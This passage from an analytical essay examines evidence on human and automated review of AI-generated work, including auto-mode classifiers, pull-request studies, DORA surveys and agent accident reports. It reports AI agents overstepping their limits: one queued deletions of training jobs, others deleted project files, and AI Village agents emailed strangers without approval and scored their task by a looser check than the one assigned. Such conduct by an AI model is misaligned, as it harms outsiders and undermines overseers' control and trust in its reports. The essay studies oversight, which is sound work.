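Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions comes closer to measuring harm. In it, 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. All sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis.

The language model that graded the sessions used 0 to 10 scales for the severity of an action and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. Manual approval performed worse at every severity level Anthropic tested.

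One weakness of this comparison is that users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. A less obvious one is that the results depend on how many sessions the safety systems flag in each mode. Suppose people run 10,000 sessions in each mode, 6 sessions in each contain serious harm, and the safety systems flag all 12. If the systems flag 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions in total, serious harm appears in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions, although the two modes are equally safe. Anthropic doesn't publish how many sessions it flagged in either mode. The numbers could easily differ, for example if a blocked command makes the safety systems more likely to flag a session.

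The grading may also favour auto mode. In auto mode, a language model decides which commands to block, and a language model also graded which sessions were harmful. If both miss the same kind of harm, the harmful action runs and is not counted. People are less likely to make the same mistakes as the grader. Anthropic's controlled trial is better evidence for auto mode, because people and the classifier judged the same commands, which Anthropic already knew were dangerous.

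Logs of blocked commands have a similar gap. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, found that the classifier had blocked something in about 10% of its sessions since mid-May. Anthropic presents this as a sign that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't separate caught harms from false stops. Descriptions of individual blocks are more informative. Inside Anthropic, the classifier stopped an agent that was trying to kill processes on about 2,000 computing units and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. This case shows that the check can prevent serious harm, but not how often it does, because Anthropic chose to publish it.

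### A company that told its engineers to double their output

The most detailed record of a review gate under pressure comes from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a twelve-month goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

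Conditions were unusually good for AI because developers could use commercial coding tools without a spending limit. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. It reached its goal in the tenth month. The researchers' main estimate is that AI use alone raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level, though this figure varies a good deal with the statistical method. Reviewers had the same extra work to do whether AI or something else had caused it.

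| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 | Speed |
| Total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many | Speed |
| People acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many | Attention available |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% | Attention, loosely |
| Share with a human reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% | Attention, more closely |
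| Share with only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% | Attention, very loosely |
| Share with automated review | about 19% | about 84% | Use of automation |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% | Acceptance |
| Share that undo an earlier change (reverts) | – | slightly lower | Harm the company noticed |

People reviewed more pull requests in the later period, though a smaller share of the total. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were about 310 in the later one. People reviewed 89 of the 100 and about 211 of the 310. The number they commented on rose from 39 to about 65, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

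There were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the 65 commented reviews come to about 43 for a group the size of the one that used to write 39. This calculation is rough, but it agrees with the company's records, in which the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. People seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for commented reviews, and most of the additional work got a silent approval, an automated review or both.

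### Was the lost review only delay?

Much of the missing human review may never have protected anyone. Half of all pull requests already got a silent approval before the surge, and automated reviewers now covered most changes. If human reviews had been stopping many faults that nothing else caught, some sign of trouble should have appeared as they became rarer, but the share of reverts didn't rise. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-labelled changes more often. Within a week of merging one, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same code repository, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. They were busier in general, and after adjustment the difference between fixes and features was close to zero.

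Commented reviews account for 18 of the 21 points that human review lost, while the share of changes approved without comment held steady. This counts against the reading that the company dropped only its empty approvals, which would have lowered the silent share and left the commented share steady. Perhaps many changes that would once have drawn comments were approved silently, and many that would have been approved silently got no human review at all. But a drop in comments doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers caught fewer problems. Some comments are questions or remarks about style, and a person has less to add when an automated reviewer has already raised the obvious points.

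The other reading is that the company's measures of harm were too coarse to detect a loss. Reverts were measured as a share of all changes, and the total number of changes had tripled, so a constant share would have meant about three times as many reverts a month. The harm to customers depends on how many faults they meet in a month, however many good changes they also receive. Bug fixes also grew faster than other work. He and colleagues estimate that AI use at the April 2026 level multiplied each developer's bug fixes by 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. Without access to the company's issue tracker, they couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

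The measure of follow-up repairs is just as imprecise. Developers opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week of 45.5% of all merged changes, so the measure mostly picks up ordinary activity. It also misses repairs by anyone other than the original author and faults that surface after two weeks. Rare but serious faults would hardly show in any of these figures. If less careful review let through one more customer data leak per 10,000 changes, the revert share would rise by at most a hundredth of a percentage point.

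The merge rate is even less conclusive. He et al. describe it as essentially flat, but the share of pull requests that nobody merged rose from 9% to 15%. Reviewers may have rejected more bad work, or authors may have abandoned more attempts because AI had made them easy to produce. The researchers also point out that a steady merge rate is weak evidence about quality when the review gate has become more lenient.

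The records make it unlikely that the number of faults the company noticed per change rose suddenly by a large amount. To conclude that the lost reviews had only caused delay, the company would also need evidence that losing them made no difference to customers. It could learn more by having engineers carefully review a random sample of the changes that had skipped human review. Counting the faults they found that the automated reviewer had missed would give an estimate of the marginal catch of human review.

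### Faster on average, slower where people looked

The reviews that remained took longer. He and colleagues compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the goal took effect, the AI-labelled ones took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. They received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. Closer reading could explain the extra time, but so could waiting, because the measured time includes hours when the reviewer is asleep or working on other requests.

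Across the whole company, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours at the peak in 2025, and this figure then fell. Reviewers had not fully caught up, however. Among pull requests that received human comments, the corresponding figure rose from about 63 hours before the surge to 114 at its peak, and was still around 73 in 2026. The company got faster overall mainly by sending fewer changes through the slower queue for human review. This is consistent with the queueing model, in which small changes in load greatly affect delays when reviewers are near capacity.

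He and colleagues consider their estimates of AI's effect on output an upper bound for the industry, because few companies offer such favourable conditions. It is unknown how far the changes in review carry over to companies with smaller budgets or older code.

### Comments per line and comments per change

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied 2,135 public repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub, belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. They counted a merged pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks, and identified AI use from traces such as a line naming Claude as co-author.

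The table leaves out accounts that submit changes in very large numbers. Its last two rows follow from the paper's monthly totals.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no trace of AI | June 2026, traces of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Lines per reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per reviewed pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

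Bodkin and colleagues emphasise the second row, in which comments per line fell by more than half, and take it as a sign of reduced attention. Part of the fall comes from larger pull requests. Comments per pull request fell by only about a quarter, and pull requests with traces of AI got as many comments as the rest. Which measure is better depends on what the extra lines are. If they are code that could contain faults, reviewers are covering less of it. If they are tool-generated lines that nobody would have read anyway, comments per line overstate the decline in review, and the researchers did include generated files.

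AI-written changes were reviewed less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points over the nine months, but the gap disappears when repositories are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of pull requests. A few busy projects with many AI-written changes and light review could therefore account for it. A study by He and colleagues similarly found that, for the same author in the same month, AI-labelled changes were about as likely as others to get a human review. At the company they studied, people reviewed a smaller share of all changes as the total grew.

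Volume seems to affect review more than the AI label does. Bodkin and colleagues looked separately at 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but only about 20% in June 2026. Over the same period, the accounts' share of all merged changes roughly tripled to 15%. In repositories that were active throughout, the drop in review was smaller, to a quarterly median of 40%. The researchers didn't examine what these accounts submitted. If it was mostly routine updates, project members may have sensibly stopped reviewing them.

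Some AI tools leave no trace, so the group with "no trace of AI" can include pull requests made with AI, which blurs all comparisons with that group. The researchers could link about 17% of pull requests to AI by the second quarter of 2026 and treat this as a minimum.

One proposal is to measure understanding directly through comprehension audits, in which an independent auditor picks a piece of work and asks the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If a quarter of all work would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, since $1 - 0.75^{17} \approx 0.99$. Nobody has yet tried this at a leading AI company. The audits would show whether someone could have recognised a fault, which a count of approvals can't do, but they wouldn't show how many faults people caught.

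### An automated reviewer can attract more work

Automated reviewers took over much of the load at the company that He and colleagues studied. It is less clear that they relieve anyone in open-source projects. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) studied agent-written pull requests on which reviewers had commented without formally approving them or requesting changes. Of the 1,176 pull requests on which only people had commented, 68.4% were merged, compared with 45.2% of the 281 on which only automated reviewers had commented.

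The paper concludes that automated reviewers should assist people, not replace them. The figures only weakly support this, because a pull request that no person commented on may have been unwanted from the start. They also measure acceptance, which falls when a gate correctly rejects bad work. The paper attributes abandonment to noisy feedback, since in 60% of the 98 abandoned cases with only automated reviewers, fewer than a third of the comments mentioned a significant problem. But it doesn't report the same count for merged pull requests, which may have received just as much noise.

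GitHub introduced its automated reviewer, Copilot, in February 2025. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) examines what happened to maintainers, the people who look after a project and decide what to merge, when they began to use it. The study compares 689 maintainers who started at different times with others who hadn't yet, using about 975,000 pull requests over two years from 3,937 repositories written mainly in Python.

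After adopting an automated reviewer, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more review comments on each. Human submissions jumped in the first month but later fell below those of the comparison group, while bot submissions kept rising. One explanation is that contributors submit more when they expect instant feedback. The cost formula in the theory section treats the number of items reaching a gate as fixed, so an owner who uses it would overestimate the time an automated reviewer saves.

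More pull requests don't necessarily mean more code to review, however. Those submitted by people contained about 14% fewer added lines after adoption. At any given moment, an open pull request from a person was about 4% more likely to be merged if Copilot had reviewed it, while one from a bot was about 21% less likely. These merge figures measure speed, and the study did not measure faults that got through review.

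Maintainers also chose when to adopt Copilot. Those who expected a busy period had more reason to switch it on, so the workload may have led to Copilot's adoption rather than the reverse. The comparison over time only partly deals with this. One of the paper's additional checks is hard to accept as printed, because it marks an effect of 0.216 as highly significant although its standard error is 0.234. Most of the bots follow fixed rules, for example to update dependencies, and only 13 of the 119 bot accounts were AI agents, so the slower merging of bots' work isn't evidence about AI-written code.

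### What accident reports leave out

Reports of accidents measure harm more directly than any of these records. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports about 13 coding agents, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Most come from GitHub issues, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. Harm had occurred in 158 reports, another 49 demonstrated an attack, and the other 83 described a weakness without a demonstrated effect. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its work.

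Among the reports of harm or attacks with enough detail, 40% involved damage that nobody could fully undo. Most users noticed at once, but 10% found out only later and 8% never did. Asking users to review the result afterwards would have been too late to prevent the lasting damage, and would have failed for the users who never noticed a problem.

Problems with human review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. Users had turned the prompts off in 80, and the prompts were uninformative in 31 (a few involved both). One user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove some duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. People who turn off a check for a harmless task can easily forget to turn it back on before a dangerous one.

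The 80 reports don't show whether turning off prompts is dangerous. They make up 28% of the total, and 25% of Claude Code's interactive sessions started with all prompts off. The similar percentages don't show that prompts make almost no difference either, because the reports cover other agents and earlier years, and sessions without prompts may be longer or involve different work. Estimating the risk would require the number of comparable sessions with and without prompts, and the number of accidents in each group.

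The reports also leave out the gate's successes, because a user who reads a prompt and refuses to let the agent erase her home directory has no accident to report. Accident reports can therefore show how gates fail, for example by hiding what a script does, but not what share of harmful actions they catch.

### Losses in other people's records

None of these datasets measures the time or trust that people outside the organisation lose. The highest level on Anthropic's severity scale is irreversible harm to a whole company, so the scale has no obvious level for an unwanted message sent to thousands of strangers. He and colleagues studied a company whose software helps its customers support their own customers, but they had no data from those customers or the people they support. The labels for the 290 accident reports record whether files were outside the project, but not whether they belonged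 to someone other than the user.

The maintainers in the Copilot study come closest, because many of them review work from strangers. But Xu and colleagues counted requests and comments, not the time spent reviewing, and did not measure whether the maintainers were glad to receive the work.

In the bookkeeping example, the log of the email campaign would contain one request, an approval nine seconds later and 300 delivered messages, whether the bookkeepers were grateful or annoyed. If a reader stopped trusting the comparison page, the only recorded change would be one fewer visit.

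## Surveys: what people who work with gates report

A log can show that a reviewer approved a change after nine seconds, but finding out whether she read it or felt rushed requires asking her. The best-known surveys on the subject come from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a Google Cloud research programme that studies how organisations build and release software. DORA concludes that approval by people outside the team, a common gate, slows releases without making them safer.

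### Approval by an outside board

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* surveyed almost 1,000 people, mostly engineers and managers, about the main application they worked on. They reported how often they released changes, how long a change took to reach users, how long it took to recover from a failure, and what share of changes caused a problem that needed repair. DORA used the answers to sort respondents into four groups by performance. The lowest group, about 12% of respondents, typically released changes between once a month and once every six months, and about half of its changes failed. In each of the other three groups, the typical failure rate was 15% or less.

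DORA also asked how changes got approved. Some organisations require a senior manager or an outside body, such as a change advisory board, to approve significant changes. Respondents in these organisations were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest group, and DORA found no evidence that their changes failed less often. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times as likely to be in the top group.

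The figure of 2.6 is less damning than it sounds. If half of all respondents had formal approval, about 17% of those respondents would be in the lowest group, compared with 7% of the rest, so most organisations with a board would still be outside that group. Speed also helps to define the groups, so a board that meets once a month pushes a team towards the lowest one simply by making it wait. The failure rate is more relevant to whether the board protects anyone.

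DORA compared two kinds of human gate but did not test having no human gate. It recommends that a teammate review every change and that automated tests catch the problems they can.

### Large batches and distant reviewers

DORA's *Streamlining change approval* gives two reasons why boards might not help. Board members are often so far from the work that they don't understand what a change will do, which would give them a low catch rate. Slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in large batches, so more can go wrong with each release. DORA reports that its data supported the second reason, but doesn't say how strong the link was.

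Batches also make failure rates hard to compare. Suppose each change has a 1% chance of containing a fault. A team that releases changes one at a time has a failure rate of 1%. If another team waits for its board and releases 50 changes together, the chance that at least one is faulty is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%.$$

Users meet the same number of faults either way. If the board catches half of them, the second team's failure rate falls only to 22%, which still looks far worse than the first team's even though half as many faults now reach users. This matters if respondents counted each release as one change, which DORA's question allows. Large batches also have a real drawback, since it takes longer to find the one bad change among 50.

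A more familiar objection is that organisations with riskier systems may both require more approvals and release more slowly. A mistake in a payment system does more harm than one in a photo album, so a careful company would slow down with or without a board. DORA checked whether industry affected performance and found an effect only in retail. But industry is a crude measure of risk, because one bank can run both a payment system and a page of job adverts. Organisations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse. DORA attributes this partly to heavy approval and partly to software whose parts depend closely on each other, which would be slow and risky to change even without a board.

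Failures may also lead to approvals. DORA observes that organisations often add approval steps after a release goes wrong, and a survey that asks everyone once can't show whether the board came before the failures. DORA recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and its own contacts, and acknowledges that this probably limited the sample to organisations already familiar with the methods it recommends.

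So the survey provides no evidence that boards work as a protective check, but it doesn't show that removing one would be harmless. Other evidence against boards is also incomplete. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a review which found that boards approved over 90% of major changes, and that some firms' boards rejected none in 2019. Approval rates don't show how many faults the boards caught or prevented.

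### The colleague's review becomes the queue

In 2019, DORA proposed review by a colleague as an alternative to slow boards. AI has since put colleague review under pressure too. In *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses and concluded that AI magnifies what an organisation already does well or badly. More than 80% of those respondents believed AI had made them more productive, according to Baolin and Harvey in *Balancing AI tensions*. Heavier use of AI was associated with more software delivered but less stable delivery.

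Baolin and Harvey also describe an analysis of 1,110 written answers from software engineers at Google, collected in the third quarter of 2025. The engineers complained about the work of checking AI output in all ten uses the analysis covers, from writing code to learning. An author can now produce a large change in minutes, but the reviewer still has to read every line, so some of the time the author saves becomes work for the reviewer.

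These answers show what bothered engineers at one company, and earlier questions in the survey may have steered them towards writing code. Other surveys found similar results. In JetBrains' 2026 survey, described in Help Net Security's *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (2026), teams using AI reported that the volume of generated changes slowed their reviews.

DORA hasn't responded by calling for an end to review. Baolin and Harvey suggest giving AI feedback to the author before a colleague sees the change, keeping changes small, and asking which of the gate's purposes other techniques could serve. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) says a May 2026 DORA report warns that organisations without strong reviews amplify chaos when they adopt AI.

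### What grew harder for 2,590 developers

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more detailed study of reviewers at a large multinational software company. The paper doesn't name the company, but three of its four authors work at Microsoft. The researchers first interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen because they review a lot of code. In July and August 2026 they emailed a survey to 28,130 people, drawn at random from those who had recently commented on code, and used 2,590 responses. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews.

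Some respondents who had worked before AI-assisted coding compared their experience then and now. Between 242 and 317 people answered each question in the table, and the rest reported no change.

| Difficulty | More often now | Less often now |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The reviewer was less thorough than they wanted to be | 47% | 19% |
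| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| The change lacked evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% |
| The author's revisions didn't address the comments | 24% | 31% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

AI did improve the descriptions of changes, probably because a language model will write one for every change. But a good description makes a change look better understood than it is, and reviewers more often met authors who couldn't explain their own code. This weakens two of the ways a gate can protect people, because an author who hasn't read the code can't have taken more care over it and can't give a useful account of it when something breaks.

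The pressure to approve quickly also came from colleagues. One interviewee said of authors, "they want an approval, they don't want a review." Another described an AI-written fix for a mail program that solved one problem but would have spoiled how nearly everyone views their mail. The team noticed the fault only after merging the fix, so the human gate had missed it.

Of the respondents asked, 56% felt more mentally drained by code review than before, and 53% had less patience and focus for it. This fits the log data from the company with the doubled output target, where silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. Both findings suggest shallow review, though they come from different companies, which may not be comparable.

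The interviewees complained about some problems that survey respondents said had become rarer, such as authors who ignore comments or repeat the same mistakes. Newman and colleagues suggest that the two groups differed because the interviewees reviewed so much more. If so, an average over all reviewers can hide serious strain on the few who do most of the reviews, and a manager who reads only the average may leave a gate with a reviewer who can no longer cope.

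### Using AI to review didn't make the volume manageable

Keeping up with reviews had become harder for 56% of respondents at the company and easier for 22%. An obvious remedy is to let AI do some of the reviewing, and 82% of respondents had already used it for review. Among those asked about its effects, 78% thought it improved the quality of their reviews and 68% thought it made them faster.

Yet respondents who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who had not. Newman and colleagues also looked at how often respondents used AI for review, whether they had seen AI-written comments, and how often they saw them. None of these measures was associated with less difficulty.

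This doesn't mean that AI reviewers are useless or add to the load, because overloaded people have the most reason to try them. One interviewee built a review agent after finding that reviews could fill an eight-hour day. The comparison could also miss a benefit that everyone shares, since 93% of respondents had seen a review bot's comments and there were few others to compare them with. But the result is evidence against assuming that an automated reviewer will clear the queue, and it fits the finding that open-source maintainers handled more pull requests after adopting Copilot's reviewer.

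Respondents preferred to move work back to the author. Asked to pick the two most helpful practices that didn't depend on AI reviewing, 27% chose expecting authors to review their own changes first, and 26% chose more information about what the author intended. LLVM's policy for outside contributors is based on the same idea. Newman and colleagues measured only how helpful respondents thought these practices were, so the practices may save reviewers' time without stopping more faults.

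### Arguments in 3,100 posts and articles

Developers also argue about review in public. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected 38,709 blog articles and Reddit threads, filtered out the irrelevant ones, and sampled 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. Language models labelled the claims in each document. The researchers used these labels to build a causal map of 67 relationships between 26 factors, such as review load and code quality.

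Several of these claims concern whether a gate protects anyone. Some writers argue that agents produce code faster than people can review it, so review delays everything. Others think AI reviewers can replace people altogether, or that an agent can check its own work. Still others worry that developers who stop reading code lose the understanding they need to spot faults later. On that view, removing a gate could do harm that no one sees for months, because the remaining reviewers gradually get worse.

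Agarwal and colleagues conclude that whether AI makes review better or worse depends on the expertise of the people involved and on how the team organises its reviews. They present this as a theory to test.

The collection shows which arguments circulate, but not how many developers have had a given experience. People with strong opinions write more posts, companies publish articles promoting the review tools they sell, and a language model may have written some of the texts. The researchers also searched for both sides, pairing a query about how AI is changing review with one about why review hasn't changed. This helps them find minority views, but a count of articles for and against would partly reflect the search terms.

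The researchers turned to people's explanations because records of public code had given contradictory answers. The share of merged agent-written pull requests that no person reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same as for human-written ones. But in 40% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Counting the developer as the author is safer for a gate meant to protect outsiders, because someone who wants the agent's work to go through is a poor substitute for a reviewer with no stake in it.

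### People on the receiving end

Newman and colleagues, like DORA, questioned people who build software, not the customers who use it. None of the 21 difficulties that Newman and colleagues list concerns whether a fault reached a user. Playtech's *Inteligența artificială scrie cod în câteva minute, dar poate crea probleme* cites a 2026 survey by PagerDuty, which sells software for handling outages. In that survey, 44% of organisations required human involvement when AI fixes problems that directly affect customers. This shows where organisations say they put a gate, but customers might give a different account of whether it helped.

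In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, open-source maintainers complain that poor AI-written contributions overwhelm them and leave them with the work of reviewing. LLVM's maintainers made the same complaint when they changed their policy. Neither source shows what share of maintainers have this problem or how much time it takes.

The reviewers in the Level Up! survey are a partial stand-in for outsiders, because they too receive work that its author may not have read. But they are paid for their time, usually know the author and can complain to a manager. A volunteer maintainer has fewer of these protections, and a bookkeeper who gets an unsolicited email has none. The burden could therefore be worse for outsiders than for these reviewers, though outsiders are also freer to ignore what they receive.

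The owner of the bookkeeping company could ask 30 of the 300 recipients, chosen at random, roughly how long they spent on the first email and whether they were glad to get it. At two minutes per bookkeeper, this would take another hour of their time. The most annoyed would probably delete her questions without answering.

### What reviewers can't report

Reviewers don't know about the faults they miss, so they judge their own catch rate by the faults they find. In Yan's experiment, the people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach but felt about as much in control as everyone else. The 78% of developers who thought AI had improved their reviews may be right, but 46% in the same survey said that at least half the time they worried their own review was insufficient after relying on AI.

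DORA's failure rates are also respondents' own estimates, so a team that rarely looks for problems may report a low rate in good faith.

Reviewers can report what they did more reliably than what their reviews achieved. In the Level Up! survey, 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted. People have little reason to admit this falsely and some reason to hide it from an employer, so the true share may be higher. The owner can likewise say truthfully whether she opened the list of 300 recipients before she approved the mailing. If she didn't, her confidence that the list was fine is very weak evidence that it was.

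## Cases: outsiders reached without a check, and checks in name only

The 300 bookkeepers are invented, but in December 2025 a group of AI agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails to real people. The agents belong to the AI Village, an experiment that the non-profit Sage runs in public. Sage gives each agent a computer and an email account, sets the group a goal and publishes the logs.

### Thank-you notes nobody had asked for

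On 22 December one of the organisers, Adam Binksmith, asked ten agents to do as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own account, includes his message. The summary of what happened next was written by a language model and carries a warning that it may contain inaccuracies, so its counts are approximate.

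According to the summary, the agents agreed within minutes that one of them would thank people who work on AI and another would email open-source maintainers. The first email to a maintainer went out just over an hour later. By Christmas Day the agents had counted 157 acts of kindness and received one clearly positive reply, from the owner of a chair-caning business. Then two well-known programmers complained. Dan Abramov wrote that spamming people is not a kindness, and Guido van Rossum wrote "Stop."

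Under the check in Binksmith's message, an act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. But recipients have to read an email before they can appreciate it, and confirming takes more of their time, so the check could only show whether an email was worth their time after it had taken that time. The agents didn't apply this check. They only verified that each email had gone out, by looking for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and for the message in the Sent folder. Under Binksmith's rule, their score on Christmas Day would have been closer to 1 than to 157.

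One of the emails went to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. Willison (2025) reconstructed this from the published logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*. The agent found Pike's address, typed the message over several short sessions and confirmed that the number of sent emails had risen from 58 to 59. This took about six minutes, and the log entries show no person approving the email. Pike responded with a furious public post.

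In November the project's organisers had already described how its agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks, most of them containing factual errors. Willison thinks the real problem is that the agents could email strangers without any human review, and that the focus on errors misses this. The email to Pike supports his view. It was a polite list of Pike's achievements, so a reviewer who looked only for mistakes would probably have approved it, and to stop it she would have had to ask whether Pike wanted a thank-you note from a machine.

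A useful gate would therefore have shown someone the plan to email strangers before the first message went out. One decision could have covered the whole campaign, as with the 300 bookkeepers. But Binksmith might have approved the plan, since he wrote afterwards that people had reacted more negatively than the organisers would have predicted. A small trial might not have warned him either, because most early recipients didn't answer, and silence can mean indifference or annoyance.

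Binksmith defends the project by saying that the agents need real-world access so that the organisers can learn how well they handle real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event. He expects that the emails wasted very little time, but concedes that he should have changed the agents' instructions sooner. Hawking quotes him in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'* as saying that it is valuable to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals.

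He may be right about the time. At two minutes each, 200 emails would take less than seven hours in total, spread over 200 people. But Pike wasn't angry about the time, and the organisers could have held the emails in an outbox and still seen what the agents chose to write and to whom. They would have lost only the replies, which the recipients had never agreed to provide.

On 26 December Binksmith told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first. The agents began preparing contributions to open-source projects instead, and 37 minutes later he ruled out code contributions and comments on GitHub too. Each rule covered only one channel, but in both cases strangers would have had to deal with something they hadn't requested. The rules were also only instructions and, as Willison points out, an agent with free use of a computer could ignore them and open another email account.

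Later that day someone suggested that the agents build a page where people could ask for help. They built one within hours, with consent boxes for visitors to tick, and asked Binksmith to approve it. He hadn't answered by the end of the day. The agents had spent four days contacting people uninvited without any approval, yet they waited for approval before letting people come to them by choice. The approval step may still have protected visitors, who would have typed personal requests into a hastily built form, but a check with no reviewer available stops good work as well as bad.

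In September 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier published two unsolicited emails in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. The senders claimed to be autonomous agents, but nobody had verified this. One reader, Damien Charlotin, replied that agents should sometimes contact outsiders, for example to report wrongdoing or get legal advice. A flat ban would block such messages, and a review gate might too if the reviewer is the person the agent wants to report.

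### When a report is cheaper to write than to read

Open-source maintainers invite strangers to send them work, so they can't refuse all unsolicited contact. The data-transfer program curl used to pay a bug bounty, a reward for reporting security flaws. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026*, describes receiving seven reports within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a security flaw, and working through them took a good while. Ten days later, he announced in *The curl bug-bounty ends on January 31, 2026* that the reward would end.

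A false report wastes the same amount of a maintainer's time whether a person or a language model wrote it, but writing one with a model takes much less work. Suppose a bounty pays \$1,000 and a poorly researched report has a 1% chance of winning it. The report is worth \$10 on average to its sender, enough to justify two minutes with a model but not a day's work. If maintainers spend an hour on each such report, they spend about 100 hours for every real flaw they find.

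Ending the reward removes the reason to send such reports, which lowers the share of bad ones without changing how anyone reviews them. But some skilled researchers may look for flaws elsewhere, which could leave curl's users exposed for longer. Curl could have kept the reward and added a gate that required a working demonstration of the flaw before a maintainer read the report. Among Stenberg's seven reports, this would also have excluded the real bugs that weren't security flaws, unless their senders had another way to report them.

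### A contribution worth the time it takes to review

LLVM explains its policy partly by how maintainers used to treat changes from strangers. They would often review a change whatever its quality, because the effort of writing it suggested that the person might become a long-term contributor. Language models have largely removed that effort, which had filtered submissions without anyone having to run a check.

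LLVM's "golden rule" is that a contribution should be worth the time spent reviewing it. The project explains the rule with a passage from a book by Nadia Eghbal, who calls a contribution extractive when the work of reviewing and merging it outweighs the benefit to the project's producers. Taken literally, the rule would exclude most beginners, whose first changes can take longer to review than a maintainer would need to write them. But LLVM also counts the chance that a beginner will stay and contribute more as a benefit.

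Suppose a newcomer's first change saves the project one hour of work and takes two hours to review. If one newcomer in five stays and later saves the project 20 hours more than reviewing their work takes, the first change is worth an average of five hours. Now suppose that for each of these newcomers, nine other people send in similar changes written by a model and never return. If the maintainers can't tell the two groups apart, the average change is worth only 1.4 hours but still takes two to review. The maintainers would then save time by ignoring all strangers, including those who would have stayed.

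A rule that keeps careless contributors away can therefore help good newcomers. LLVM requires contributors to review AI output themselves before any maintainer spends time on it. It bans agents that act in the project's spaces without human approval and tools that post review comments no person has checked. If a contribution seems to break the policy, a maintainer can paste a standard reply asking the contributor to justify it, which takes seconds instead of hours. LLVM also mentions evidence that makes a change easier to trust, such as a machine-checked proof of correctness.

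The rule burdens good newcomers too. Many young programmers learn with AI tools, but LLVM forbids them for the easy tasks it sets aside for beginners. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* goes further and tells people not to use AI to solve problems they couldn't solve without it. This could exclude someone who used a model to learn and now fully understands the solution. It is unknown how many good contributors such rules put off.

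Participants in the public debate on LLVM's draft, *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, also doubted that the project could enforce it. Maintainers can't see whether contributors have read the code they submit. They can ask questions, but a contributor can post a model's answers, which wastes even more of the reviewer's time than admitting ignorance. One participant found AI-written text hard to reject because it is often correct but far too long. Another pointed out that a company can dismiss an employee who misuses AI, but an open project has no similar power over the public. This participant didn't know what safeguards would protect reviewers' time.

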